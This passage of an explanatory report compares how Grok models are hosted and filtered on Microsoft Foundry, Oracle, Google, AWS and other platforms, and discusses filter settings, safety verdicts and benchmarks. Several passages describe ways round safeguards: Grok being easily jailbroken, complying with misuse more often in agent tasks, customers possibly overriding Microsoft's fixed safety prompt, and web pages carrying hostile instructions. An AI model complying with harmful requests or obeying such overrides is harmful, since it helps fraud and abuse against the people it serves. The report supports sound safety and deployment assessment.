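| Switch off jailbreak detection | Any customer |
| Switch off the checks for copied text and code | Any customer |
| Label the four harms without blocking them | Approved customers |
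| Switch off the filter for the four harms | Approved customers |

The most important change an operator can make is to block only high-severity content. The filter then lets through medium-severity content, which by Microsoft's definitions includes dehumanising insults and instructions for a violent attack. The operator can configure the filter separately for requests and answers, and can apply different settings to a single call. When the filter blocks content, xAI advises Foundry customers to review their settings and change the thresholds "if needed".

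The names of the filter settings can be misleading. Some of Microsoft's tables label "Low" as the "least restrictive" setting, but according to the description beside it, "Low" flags everything from low severity upwards, which makes it the strictest. An operator who relied on the label and chose "Low" to reduce false alarms would get more false alarms.

Customers need Microsoft's approval to switch off the filters for the four harm categories, and most have almost no way to get it. Only "managed customers" may apply, and Microsoft says nobody can currently become one. Microsoft links that restriction to OpenAI's models, but it says elsewhere that customers need approval to switch off the filter on any Azure Direct model, a group that includes Grok.

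In an agent, a model uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks. The agent inherits the model's filter settings unless the operator gives it its own, which then replace the model's completely. If a company blocks violent content strictly on its Grok deployment but builds an agent with looser settings, the looser settings apply. The filter can also check what an agent sends to a tool and what comes back, but this feature is still in preview and works only if the operator adds those checks. This gap matters for Grok because Grok 4.20 complied with harmful requests far more often in agent tasks than in chat.

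### Whether the filter is on by default for Grok

Microsoft and xAI describe the filter differently. When Microsoft announced Grok 4, it wrote that Content Safety was "on by default" and quoted a price that included it. xAI calls the filter layers "optional" in its guide to Foundry, last updated in June 2026.

Microsoft's documentation indicates that a customer who deploys Grok without changing the filter settings gets a filter that blocks content of medium and high severity. Models that Microsoft sells directly get this default filter automatically, and the catalogue pages *grok-4.3* and *grok-4.6* both carry the label "Direct from Azure". A Microsoft template for setting up models lists xAI among the possible developers and attaches the default filter unless the customer specifies another, whether the customer pays by use or reserves capacity.

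Microsoft's page for Grok 4.3 also contractually requires customers to use the filter, whereas its *Grok 4* (2025) said only that they "should" use Content Safety with Grok 4. The page for Grok 4.6 doesn't mention the filter, but the default still applies because Microsoft sells that model directly too.

xAI's word "optional" may go back to an earlier arrangement. In Microsoft's *Announcing Grok 3 and Grok 3 Mini on Azure AI Foundry* (2025), Microsoft itself wrote that customers had "the option to enable content filtering" on Grok 3's answers through what it called serverless APIs. For that older kind of deployment, Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* describes a filter that was on by default but that the customer could switch off. xAI might also simply mean that customers can adjust the filter.

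The answer still depends on how a customer runs the model.

| Way of running a model on Foundry | Content filter |
|---|---|
| Standard deployment, used for the Grok models Microsoft sells | On by default |
| Older serverless deployment, apparently used for Grok 3 | On by default, but the customer could switch it off |
| Managed compute, for open-weight and custom models | None built in |
| Instant models (preview), which need no deployment | Not specified |

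With managed compute, Microsoft supplies the graphics processors, and customers choose a model or bring their own. The service supports SGLang, the program used in xAI's instructions for Grok 2.5. If a company ran Grok 2.5's open weights there, the model would be on Microsoft's computers, at a Microsoft address, without a built-in filter. The company could still send each request and answer to Content Safety, as Microsoft suggests, but it would have to write the software to do so.

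### A hateful leaflet and a polite fraud

Suppose someone using a website built on Grok 4.3 with the default filter asks for a leaflet that calls immigrants vermin and urges readers to drive them out by force. A call for violence against a group is high severity, so the filter would probably block the request. If it missed the request and Grok wrote the leaflet, the filter could still block the leaflet when it checked the answer.

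The other person, the swindler, asks Grok to write his letter to the pensioner. The letter is courteous and contains no hatred, sex, violence or self-harm, so the filter would probably rate it safe in all four categories and pass it even at the strictest setting. Jailbreak detection is unlikely to help, because he asks openly and doesn't try to trick the model. He says the letter is for a fraud, but no category covers fraud. The filter might catch a cruder letter that threatened the pensioner, because Microsoft counts intimidation as violence.

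A false political claim can pass the filters in the same way. For example, a short, sober news item falsely reporting that a candidate has withdrawn from an election contains nothing hateful or violent. Holocaust denial is an exception because Microsoft classes it as hate. Microsoft does have a check for deceptive content about political candidates, but lists it only for OpenAI's image generators and not for text.

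Another optional check, for "groundedness", is off by default. It compares an answer with source documents that the operator supplies, so it could flag the false news item if the operator had supplied an accurate report about the candidate. When a user asks the model to make something up, the check has no source document to compare the answer with.

An operator can fill some of these gaps by blocking particular words or by training a custom category, which it does by giving Microsoft's service examples of what to block. A bank could train one on scam letters, for example, though Microsoft warns that custom categories currently work well only in English. That would protect the bank's own chatbot, but it wouldn't stop a swindler from generating scam letters through his own Azure account.

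### How a filter differs from a refusal

A filter can hide what Grok writes but, unlike refusal training, doesn't change it. If Grok tends to write hateful leaflets on request, it will still write them with the filter on, and an approved customer who turns the filter off will see them.

The filter classifies text the same way whichever company trained the model, so Microsoft can easily offer it on many models, but it doesn't make them equally safe. Suppose the filter misses one in ten hateful answers. If 1,000 provocative requests draw 10 hateful answers from one model and 200 from another, users will see one from the first and 20 from the second. Microsoft found Grok 4.3 less safe than the other models it tested and sells directly, so more harmful text would probably get past the filter from Grok than from those models.

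A model trained to refuse can also consider the user's purpose, such as the one the swindler stated, while a filter only applies its categories. The filter can therefore block too much as well. An engineer who describes a fatal machine accident for a court may write about injuries in enough detail to set off the violence filter, although few models would refuse to help with such a report. A model can also explain its refusal or offer to help in another way, while a filter returns an error code.

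The filter's main advantage is that it works independently of Grok. If a jailbreak gets Grok to write a hateful leaflet, the text is still hateful, so the filter may catch it when it checks the answer. This second check is worth having for a model that is easy to jailbreak, as Grok 4 was at its launch.

### How often the filter is wrong

A filter can miss harmful text or block harmless text. Microsoft's guides to the categories and settings describe what the filter should catch, but they give no rate for either error. xAI, by contrast, has published the miss rates of its own biology and chemistry filters.

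Microsoft writes on its page for Grok 4.3 that the required safeguards "will probably not mitigate all the risks", and that the filter may not cover some kinds of harm. It tells customers to run their own evaluations before they use the model.

Even a low rate of false alarms matters, because most requests to an ordinary business chatbot are harmless. Suppose the housing association's chatbot receives 100,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. If the filter catches 90% of the harmful messages and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, it blocks 90 harmful messages and 999 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten blocked messages are harmless. These figures are invented, but they show why an operator might raise the threshold even on a fairly accurate filter, which would let more harmful text through.

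An operator can measure both rates on its own traffic. Microsoft can return the filter's severity rating with each reply, even for text the filter doesn't block. The operator could have people judge a sample of messages and compare their verdicts with the ratings. It would need a separate sample for each category and language, since a good result for English hate speech wouldn't show how well the filter recognises self-harm in Polish.

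### What xAI's filters cover and Microsoft's do not

A customer who moves from xAI's servers to Foundry gets Microsoft's filters instead of xAI's, and the two sets cover different dangers. The table compares the filters SpaceXAI describes for Grok 4.6 with Microsoft's default filters for text.

| Danger | xAI's filters | Microsoft's default filter |
|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | Yes | Yes |
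| Self-harm | Yes | Yes |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Only where the text counts as violence |
| Hacking | Yes | No category |
| Hate speech | Not listed | Yes |
| Adult sexual content | Not listed | Yes |
| Violence and terrorism in general | Not listed | Yes |
| Jailbreak attempts | Not listed | Yes, in requests |
| Fraud | Not listed | No category |
| False political claims | Not listed | No category |

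xAI aims its filters at a few severe dangers, some of them highly technical. Microsoft's categories resemble those of a website moderator and suit a company that doesn't want its chatbot to insult customers. For that company, Foundry probably filters more of what it worries about than xAI's own service does. A customer of xAI's API may not have had xAI's filters to begin with.

The most serious loss of protection is in biology and chemistry. Microsoft's violence category includes weapons and instructions for mass harm, so it may well catch a request that describes an attack. But Microsoft's categories don't mention the laboratory methods that xAI's filter targets. Microsoft could add a specialised filter for Grok, or an operator could try to train a custom category, though few businesses would have the expertise to choose the training examples.

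Hacking is a similar case. Microsoft's filter would flag instructions for violence against infrastructure, but password-stealing software fits none of its four harm categories. The check for copied code doesn't help, because it detects matches with public code, not malicious code.

Neither company's filters cover fraud, forged documents or the manufacture of illegal drugs. On Foundry, the only safeguards against such requests are therefore Grok's trained refusals and any system prompt that Microsoft or the operator supplies.

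## Microsoft's safety tests of Grok and the prompt it added

Microsoft has tested Grok since the summer of 2025 and repeatedly rated it below other models that Microsoft sells directly. The company also added its own safety prompt for Grok 4.1.

### A fast launch and a slow one

Microsoft first offered Grok on 19 May 2025, when it added Grok 3 and the smaller Grok 3 Mini to Foundry, then called Azure AI Foundry. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had pushed to have them ready for the company's developer conference that month, according to *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (Çıtak, 2025), which retells a report by The Verge. At the time, Microsoft let customers turn safety "up or down", from "maximum openness for research" to strict limits for a public app. The announcement didn't compare Grok 3's safety with that of any other model.

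Grok 4 took much longer. It came out on 9 July, days after the Grok chatbot had posted pro-Hitler messages on X. Microsoft spent that month attacking the model to find its weaknesses, and one source described some of the early reports as "very ugly". The company prepared a private preview for a few customers instead of launching Grok 4 for everyone. This was unusual, because Microsoft normally offered OpenAI's new models on the day of their release and had rushed to add DeepSeek's R1 earlier that year.

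The "very ugly" remark comes from an anonymous source, and no named Microsoft spokesperson would comment. The rest of the story is easier to confirm, because Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials* also reports a private preview and a period of testing, and Microsoft later judged the model unfavourably.

On 29 September 2025, Microsoft opened Grok 4 to all Foundry customers. It wrote in its announcement, *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry*, that it had spent a month working with xAI on "responsible design" and had run a series of safety tests on the model. It warned that Grok 4 was not a "deploy and forget model" and referred readers to the model's page in Foundry's catalogue for the test results.

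Four days earlier, Microsoft had released a preview of Grok 4 Fast. *Announcing the Grok 4 Fast Models from xAI* (Moneypenny, 2025), a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, contained no safety warning.

Microsoft's next releases came on 27 February 2026, when it declared Grok 4 ready for production use and began a preview of the non-reasoning variant of Grok 4.1 Fast. The reasoning variant followed on 4 March, Grok 4.20 in April, Grok 4.3 in May and Grok 4.6 in August.

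### How the warnings changed

Most of Grok's catalogue pages include Microsoft's conclusions from its own safety tests. In September 2025, Microsoft called Grok 4 "less aligned" than the other models it had tested and sold directly. It reported a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks, and said Grok 4 might produce explicit content more readily than other models.

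"Aligned" is a vague word that usually means behaving as the developer intends. Microsoft described Grok 4.3 more plainly, calling it "less safe" than the other models, more likely to produce hateful, sexual or violent content or to glorify self-harm, and easier to jailbreak.

| Model | Date of the page | Microsoft's verdict | Safety message and Microsoft's filter | Microsoft's own safety prompt |
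|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast, reasoning | September 2025 | None | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Grok 4 | September 2025 | "Less aligned" | Customers "should" use both | Not mentioned |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | May 2026 | "Less aligned" | Customers "should" use both | Yes |
| Grok 4.20, reasoning | May 2026 | Repeats the verdict on Grok 4.1 | Repeats the advice for Grok 4.1 | Described for Grok 4.1 |
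| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | June 2026 | "Less safe" | Both required | Not mentioned |
| Grok 4.3 | September 2026 | "Less safe" | Both required | Not mentioned |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | None | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Microsoft probably rewrote its standard warning, so the harsher wording doesn't show that Grok became more dangerous. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning* (2026) still used "less aligned" and "should". By June, Microsoft's *grok-4-1-fast-non-reasoning* used "less safe" and "require", in a passage that matches the one on Grok 4.3 almost word for word. The May and June pages concern the same generation of Grok, though the variant without reasoning may have done worse in a separate test.

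In May 2026, Microsoft's page for Grok 4.20, *Grok 4.2 Reasoning* (2026), contained the whole warning about the previous model, with the name Grok 4.1 still in it. The page contained no verdict on Grok 4.20 itself. Microsoft may have assumed that the older result also applied to the new model, or someone may have copied the text without updating it.

Microsoft's announcements gave customers a milder account of the risks. Moneypenny (2026), in *Grok 4.0 Goes GA in Microsoft Foundry and Grok 4.1 Fast Arrives*, wrote that Grok 4.1 Fast "may demonstrate increased risks in safety testing". Six weeks later, Moneypenny (2026), in *Grok 4.20 is now available in Microsoft Foundry*, mentioned no such risks for Grok 4.20 and repeated xAI's description of it as more predictable and controllable. In a digest for developers on 30 May, Microsoft (2026) described Grok 4.3 as riskier than "some other" models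 it sells directly. The catalogue compares Grok 4.3 with the other models in general, so it is unclear whether it ranked last or near the bottom.

Microsoft's verdicts on Grok are probably sincere, although it had mixed motives for publishing these warnings. It earns money when customers use Grok, so a warning that deters them reduces its sales. But a customer who ignored a warning would also find it harder to blame Microsoft afterwards. Musk had named Microsoft as a defendant in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which could have given it a reason to damage Grok. However, a company trying to do that would be unlikely to write such friendly announcements and leave most of its criticism in the catalogue.

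### The numbers behind the verdicts

Microsoft has made its verdicts on Grok's safety public without the numbers behind them. In its catalogue text, it refers customers to a benchmark tab and a chart inside Foundry, and states that the chart shows "significantly higher jailbreak success rates" for Grok 4.3. Neither the text nor Microsoft's announcements give a rate for Grok or name a model it did worse than. In September 2025, Microsoft promised to "disclose new safety scores" for Grok 4, but its later announcements contain none.

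In June 2025, *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry* (Liu, 2025) introduced Microsoft's safety ranking and the chart that plots safety against quality. The ranking uses HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests on seven subjects, including hacking, chemical and biological weapons, misinformation and harassment. Microsoft sends these requests to each model and judges the answers with HarmBench's own evaluators. The result is an "attack success rate", where lower is safer.

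The overall safety score combines three groups of requests: standard ones, ones that depend on a particular context, and ones for copyrighted text. Reciting song lyrics on request therefore worsens a model's score, as does helping a hacker, so two models with the same score could pose quite different risks.

Despite its name, the attack success rate measures how often a model answers harmful requests that contain no jailbreak. According to Microsoft's *Model benchmarks*, the company sends HarmBench's requests unchanged and turns its content filter off, so the rate describes the model without that filter. The remark about Grok 4.3 is therefore puzzling, because a chart based on this method can't show how often jailbreaks succeed. Microsoft may be using "jailbreak" loosely, or it may have added a test that it doesn't describe.

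HarmBench can't be the only basis for Microsoft's verdicts. The company writes that Grok 4.3 is more likely to produce sexual content and to glorify self-harm, but neither is among HarmBench's seven subjects. Those findings presumably come from Microsoft's internal tests, whose design it hasn't published.

Foundry ranks models on two other safety benchmarks, neither of which measures refusals. ToxiGen tests how well a model recognises hate speech about 13 minority groups, but a model could do this well and still write hate speech when asked. WMDP tests knowledge that would be useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks, so a high score indicates greater potential for misuse. Microsoft leaves its default filter on for WMDP, but the filter doesn't target those subjects. xAI ran WMDP on Grok 4.20 without safeguards, and the model answered 91% of the biology questions and 90% of the chemistry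 questions correctly, compared with human baselines of 61% and 43%.

Stanford University's results give some idea of what Microsoft may have seen in Grok 4. Stanford also used HarmBench, but it reports safety on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists these scores from autumn 2025:

| Model | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests |
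|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| Grok 4 | 0.40 | 0.92 |

Grok 4 came last on both tests, consistent with Microsoft's verdict. On HarmBench it was far behind GPT-5 but only slightly behind R1, which Microsoft also offered on Foundry, so "less aligned than other models" could describe a large gap or a small one, depending on the other model. Microsoft's figures may differ from Stanford's, since the two may have used different requests or judged the answers differently.

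Outside evidence on Grok 4.1 Fast supports the same conclusion. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* found that the model lagged "significantly behind" OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on tests that combine pictures and text, where GPT-5.2 gave a safe answer 92% of the time.

### What Microsoft requires of customers

A company that uses Grok 4.3 on Foundry must use two safeguards, the content filter and a "system safety message". The filter is on by default, so the company only has to leave it on. The safety message is a prompt that the company has to supply itself.

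Microsoft's *Safety system message templates* offers text for this purpose. One template, for chatbots that answer from documents, tells the model to keep summaries faithful to the source and not to change dates, numbers or names. This template would suit the housing association's chatbot, which answers tenants' questions, but it covers accuracy and would not help against requests for hate speech.

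The catalogue page doesn't specify which dangers the message has to cover or how Microsoft checks that it exists, so a company could write a single vague sentence and argue that it had complied. In its digest of 30 May, Microsoft told developers to treat Grok 4.3's risks as "a deployment checklist item, not a footnote". But the sample code in the same article gives Grok a system message that calls it "a highly intelligent, helpful AI assistant" and contains no safety rule. A developer who copied the code would start without the safeguard that the catalogue requires.

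Since the two safeguards will probably leave some risks, Microsoft tells customers to run their own tests before putting Grok 4.3 into production, and offers a tool for this. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluations transparency note*, a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4o attacks the customer's application, and another GPT-4o model labels the answers by severity. The housing association could use the tool to test how well Grok, the filter and its own safety message work together, which is more useful to it than a ranking of models with the filter off.

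This approach relies on the customer, which is its weakness. If a swindler opens his own Azure account, a safety prompt can restrain him only if Microsoft supplies it.

### The prompt that customers cannot disable

Microsoft added a safety prompt to its deployment of Grok 4.1. In the announcement of 27 February 2026, Moneypenny described it as "a system-applied safety prompt that cannot be disabled" and wrote that customers were expected not to bypass or interfere with it. The catalogue page for the reasoning variant repeats this and explains that the prompt is meant to improve safety and "enterprise reliability" after the poor test results.

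The prompt Microsoft added presumably works the same way as on xAI's servers. Microsoft had apparently done something similar before for another purpose. Moneypenny explained in 2025 that the two variants of Grok 4 Fast have the same weights and that a system prompt keeps one of them from reasoning.

Microsoft's prompt shows that a host can rebuild a safeguard that didn't come with the model. The prompt is harder to weaken than Microsoft's content filter, which customers can loosen. It is added automatically and applies to all customers, whether honest or fraudulent.

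The prompt's effect is much less clear because Microsoft hasn't published the wording. If the prompt forbids help with fraud, as xAI's does, it could stop the forged bank letter, which the content filter would probably let through. If it deals only with hate, sex, violence and self-harm, it covers the same categories as the filter, and stopping the letter would depend on Grok's trained refusals.

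Microsoft hasn't said whether it based its prompt on xAI's. It knew that xAI had one, because Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* (2025) describes the fixed prompt that xAI uses in its own API. But copying that prompt wouldn't have solved the problem Microsoft reported. xAI's prompt mainly forbids help with serious crimes and leaves operators to restrict explicit content, which also worried Microsoft, so Microsoft would have had to add its own rules.

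There is also no published measurement of how well the prompt works. Microsoft presents it as a response to the test results, so it probably ran those tests on Grok 4.1 without the prompt. It hasn't reported a second result with the prompt. SplxAI's tests of Grok 4 suggest the effect could be large, but Grok 4.1 had different safety training, and SplxAI wrote its own prompt.

A customer who can't disable the prompt may still be able to weaken it. Customers control the system message sent with each call, and could use it to tell Grok that earlier rules no longer apply. Whether this works depends on which instructions Grok was trained to prioritize. Microsoft asks customers not to try to bypass the prompt, which suggests it thinks this may be possible.

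It is uncertain which models have the prompt. The announcement covers Grok 4.1 Fast in general, but by June 2026 the page for the variant without reasoning no longer mentioned the prompt. The page for Grok 4.20 described it only in the passage about Grok 4.1. The pages for Grok 4, Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.6 don't mention one.

The pages that require customers to write their own safety prompt don't mention Microsoft's. Microsoft may have dropped its prompt when it introduced the requirement, or it may equally have kept the prompt and stopped advertising it. Dropping it would weaken safety, because customers can ignore the requirement. An operator that wants to be sure of having a safety prompt should therefore write one.

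### No verdict on Grok 4.6

Grok 4.6 became available on Foundry on 26 August 2026. Three days later, Microsoft's page for the model listed its abilities and suitable uses, and advised against a few other uses, such as medical or legal decisions without human oversight. The page didn't compare the model's safety with that of other models or require customers to use a safety message or the filter.

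The page also ruled out "attempts to bypass built-in safety mechanisms", so Grok 4.6 on Foundry has some safeguards. These could be the model's trained refusals, the default filter, a prompt from Microsoft or all three.

Microsoft's announcement, which survives in a copy on another company's site (Argonsys' *Grok 4.6 comes to Microsoft Foundry Models*), doesn't compare the model's safety with that of its rivals either. In it, Microsoft invites customers to run their own evaluations before deploying the model.

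Microsoft published no verdict on Grok 4.6, but that does not show that the model passed its tests. Microsoft also published no verdict on Grok 4 Fast in September 2025, the same month it called the closely related Grok 4 "less aligned". The page for Grok 4.6 was only three days old, the model was still in preview, and Microsoft has rewritten its warnings before. The tests may have been unfinished, or Microsoft may have decided to stop publishing such comparisons. After a year of unfavourable verdicts, it would also have had good reason to announce a clear improvement if it had found one.

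A company that uses Grok 4.6 is safer assuming that Microsoft's advice on Grok 4.3 still applies. The advice is easy to follow because the filter is already on and a basic safety message takes minutes to write.

### How xAI describes the same models

xAI's own reports are much more favourable. In 2025, xAI wrote that its safeguards for Grok 4 "curtail a majority of the risk", and xAI judged that Grok 4 Fast presented "a low risk" of malicious use. Of Grok 4.20, xAI wrote that it refuses "almost all harmful requests in chat mode", even under attack. The company also let outside evaluators test an early version of that model, with a focus on catastrophic risks, but it didn't publish their findings in its report.

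Both companies can be right because they tested different things. xAI's refusal test covers serious crimes, while Microsoft also counts hateful and sexual content, much of which is legal. xAI doesn't consider every such answer a fault, since it trains Grok not to refuse "sensitive or controversial queries". A chatbot could refuse every criminal request in xAI's test and still embarrass the company using it by telling a customer an obscene joke.

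xAI and Microsoft also tested Grok under different conditions. xAI measured Grok 4 with its safety prompt in place, whereas Microsoft runs HarmBench with its filter off and doesn't mention any prompt. If Microsoft tested Grok 4 without one, it measured a model with less protection than the one in xAI's report. xAI also doesn't compare its models' results with those of other developers, and an answer rate close to zero can still be higher than a rival's.

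Microsoft's catalogue could easily lead a customer to conclude that some of xAI's safeguards and scores apply to Microsoft's copies of the models. Its page for Grok 4 Fast repeats xAI's answer rate of 0.00, which xAI measured with its own prompt in place. Its page for the reasoning variant of Grok 4.1 Fast lists input filters among the safety techniques, although xAI's input filters run on xAI's servers.

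xAI's own figures for Grok 4.1 support Microsoft's concern. They come from the automated audit that xAI published with Grok 4.20 in April 2026 and cover scenarios in which the system prompt didn't encourage misuse.

| Rate of cooperation with misuse | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In chat | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| In agent tasks | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.18 |

Grok 4.1 was the most willing of the three to help, both in chat and in agent tasks. Microsoft had added its safety prompt to this generation less than six weeks earlier. The match is not exact, because Microsoft offers the Fast variants of Grok 4.1, which xAI's table doesn't list separately. The audit also suggests that the warning Microsoft copied from Grok 4.1 may be too harsh for Grok 4.20, at least where the operator's system prompt doesn't encourage misuse.

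xAI has made no known public reply to Microsoft's verdicts. Its announcement of August 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.6 on Microsoft Foundry* (2026), recommends Foundry as a place to compare Grok 4.6 with other leading models and doesn't mention how earlier versions did in Microsoft's own comparison. The model card for Grok 4.6 came out two weeks before the model reached Foundry, and the list of channels in it doesn't include Microsoft's cloud. SpaceXAI's safety results in that card therefore don't show how the model behaves with Microsoft's filter or with any prompt that Microsoft may have added.

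## Other clouds and gateways, and who runs the model on each

Microsoft runs the copies of Grok on Foundry, so its filter and any prompt it adds apply there. Several other companies offer Grok, but its name in a model list doesn't show whose servers run it. xAI's safety prompt and input filters can apply only if xAI handles the request or has given them to the company that does.

### How to find out who runs the model

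The data protection terms are usually the best clue to who runs the model, since business customers need to know which company receives their data. If xAI receives it, xAI can apply its own safeguards to the request. If the data stays with a cloud company, those safeguards can work only if that company has installed a copy of them.

The licence terms are a weaker clue to who runs the model, because xAI's rules can apply even when another company runs it. On Foundry, Microsoft licenses Grok to customers under its own agreement, but it adds xAI's Acceptable Use Policy and gives xAI the right to enforce that policy. xAI could therefore take legal action against someone who uses Grok on Foundry for fraud, even though that person's requests never reach xAI's servers.

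It is hardest to find out who sets the system prompt. Customers know their own system message, but the host or xAI may put other text before it. Asking the model to repeat that text is unreliable, because it may refuse or make something up.

### Oracle

Oracle's cloud has offered Grok since 2025, but where the model runs has changed. In August of that year, according to Oracle's *xAI Grok 3*, xAI hosted the model externally and a customer's call might go to an xAI location. By September, according to Oracle's *xAI Grok 4 (New)*, the models were in an Oracle data centre, in "a tenancy provisioned for xAI", and xAI managed them. A tenancy is a customer's own closed-off part of a cloud, so xAI appears to run Grok on Oracle's machines much as any other business runs its software there. Oracle's *Generative AI Dedicated Cluster Shapes by Region* now describes all ten Grok models on offer this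 way, including Grok 3, which kept its name after the move.

xAI manages these models, so it could apply its safety prompt and filters as it does on its own API, but Oracle's Grok documentation mentions neither. xAI hasn't said whether the servers where it always adds its safety prompt include those in Oracle's building.

According to Oracle's *Generative AI Service FAQ*, xAI processes the data on "zero data retention endpoints". xAI therefore probably has nothing to examine if someone later discovers misuse, as with the zero-retention option on its own service.

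Oracle's *xAI Grok 4.1 Fast* covers the model's modes, limits and settings, and what to do if the model doesn't respond. It contains no safety warning, although Microsoft rated the same model as less aligned than the others it had tested.

### Grok inside Microsoft's Copilot Studio

Copilot Studio is a Microsoft product that companies use to build AI agents. Microsoft's US customers have been able to choose Grok 4.1 Fast there since 19 February 2026, but only after an administrator in their organisation switches it on. Microsoft runs the model on Foundry, but in Copilot Studio xAI's models run "outside Microsoft-managed environments", according to Microsoft's *More choice, more flexibility*, and xAI's enterprise terms govern their use.

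According to a Microsoft notice to administrators, which the website PUPUWEB reposted as *xAI Grok 4.1 Fast now available in Copilot Studio for US customers* (2026), data sent to Grok leaves Microsoft's "compliance and audit boundaries", and Microsoft's product terms and data protection agreement don't apply. Copilot Studio also offers Anthropic's models, but Microsoft's own terms cover those because Anthropic has been a Microsoft subprocessor since January 2026, meaning a contractor that handles customers' data under Microsoft's oversight.

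Microsoft also warns customers not to use these outside models for production work in Copilot Studio, citing slowdowns, limited capacity and uncertain future support rather than safety.

Eight days after Grok 4.1 Fast reached Copilot Studio, Microsoft announced it on Foundry with a default filter and a safety prompt that customers couldn't disable. Copilot Studio instead sends requests to xAI, whose own safety prompt and filters could apply, but Microsoft doesn't mention them in its announcement. It also doesn't say whether it adds its own prompt there or checks Grok's answers before returning them.

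Microsoft says every model in Copilot Studio goes through security, safety and quality evaluations before rollout. It hasn't published the results for Grok 4.1 Fast in that product, so customers can't tell whether Microsoft tested the model with xAI's safeguards in place.

The two companies' filters cover different dangers, so neither arrangement is safer for every kind of request. Foundry's filter would protect better against hate speech, while xAI's, if it is active in Copilot Studio, would protect better against questions about growing a dangerous pathogen.

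The privacy terms may also make it harder for xAI to improve its filters. xAI trains them partly on real traffic, but it doesn't keep customers' data from Copilot Studio. If somebody invented a new way to trick the filter there, xAI would presumably have no record of it to learn from.

### Google Cloud

Google released Grok 4.3 as a preview on 27 May 2026, according to Google Cloud, and by December it also offered Grok 4.20, 4.6 and 4.7. Google Cloud's *xAI Grok models* describes these as "managed APIs" on its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, the successor to Vertex AI. Customers send requests to a Google address, and xAI's June 2026 guide, *Google Cloud Vertex AI*, states that Google's policies govern how the data is processed and kept. Google therefore appears to run the models itself, though neither company says so explicitly.

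Google's Grok pages don't mention a content filter, a safety prompt or any safety warning. xAI's guide to using Grok on Google's cloud doesn't mention xAI's own safety prompt or input filters either. It says that most prompts will "transfer with minimal changes" for customers moving from xAI's API. That is presumably true of prompts the customers wrote, but they don't control xAI's safety prompt and so can't move it. Unlike xAI's guide to Foundry, the Google guide doesn't advise customers to write system prompts that set safety boundaries.

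Google Cloud uses automated classifiers to check for misuse. If they detect suspicious activity, Google may store the customer's prompts for up to 90 days, have employees examine them and close the account. By default, Google doesn't log prompts in this way for customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement. Google describes the process under a heading about its own models but applies it to all its generative AI services, so it probably covers Grok.

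Google monitors some other companies' models more strictly. For models it classes as "Advanced AI", it logs every prompt and answer for up to 30 days, and both Google and the developer search the logs for abuse. The list includes every version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna, but no Grok model. A swindler who asked Grok to write a letter would therefore be less likely to leave a record than one who asked a listed model.

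### Amazon Bedrock

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells access to AI models through a service called Bedrock. AWS added Grok 4.3 to Bedrock in June 2026 and Grok 4.6 in August, and its *xAI* page now also lists Grok 4.7. Amazon runs the models on its own software and computers.

Customers can send requests to Amazon Bedrock at two addresses, or endpoints, called bedrock-runtime and bedrock-mantle. According to AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*, Amazon's content filters, called Guardrails, work only on bedrock-runtime, although the same software runs the models behind both endpoints.

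AWS offers Grok 4.3 only on the bedrock-mantle endpoint, including in a region for US government customers. Amazon's own filters don't work on that endpoint, so a customer who wants a filter has to arrange one separately. Microsoft, by contrast, requires customers to use its filter with this model.

Grok 4.6 is available on both the bedrock-runtime and bedrock-mantle endpoints. Customers who choose bedrock-runtime should be able to add Guardrails, but they have to do so themselves, and AWS's sample code calls the model without them. Amazon charges the same for a given model on both endpoints, but its built-in tools, such as web search, work only on bedrock-mantle. Customers who want those tools therefore have to give up Guardrails, even though web search can expose their agent to pages that may contain hostile instructions.

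Amazon's pages for Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.6 explain how to set the amount of reasoning. They don't contain a safety warning or mention xAI's prompt or filters.

Amazon says the software behind Bedrock has a "zero operator access" design. If the name is accurate, Amazon's staff can't read customers' requests, and it is largely up to customers to spot misuse. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports SpaceXAI Grok 4.6 with Cross Region Inferencing* (2026) notes that customers can send logs of their Grok use to their own storage. Those logs would help a housing association find out who had misused its chatbot, but a swindler with his own account has no reason to keep them.

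### Databricks and Snowflake

Databricks and Snowflake sell software for storing and analysing company data, and both let customers use Grok on that data. SpaceXAI lists them among the "model gateways" for Grok 4.6, which suggests that they forward requests to another company that runs the model.

Databricks, by contrast, says it hosts every model on its list unless the entry names another company, and the entries for Grok 4.6 and 4.7 name none. Its *Applicable model terms* list only one developer, TypeSafe AI, as hosting its own model. But Databricks uses "hosted" loosely. It says it hosts Claude Fable 5.2 "through Amazon Bedrock", and it provides one of Google's models through Google's cloud. Grok could also be running on a third company's computers, with that company's filter settings.

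Databricks customers are responsible for complying with xAI's terms. The only warning in the Grok entries on Databricks' model list is that AI models can make mistakes, and almost every other entry has the same warning. The entry for Claude Fable 5.2 includes a notice that prompts and answers are kept for 30 days for safety checks, but the Grok entries contain no mention of such checks.

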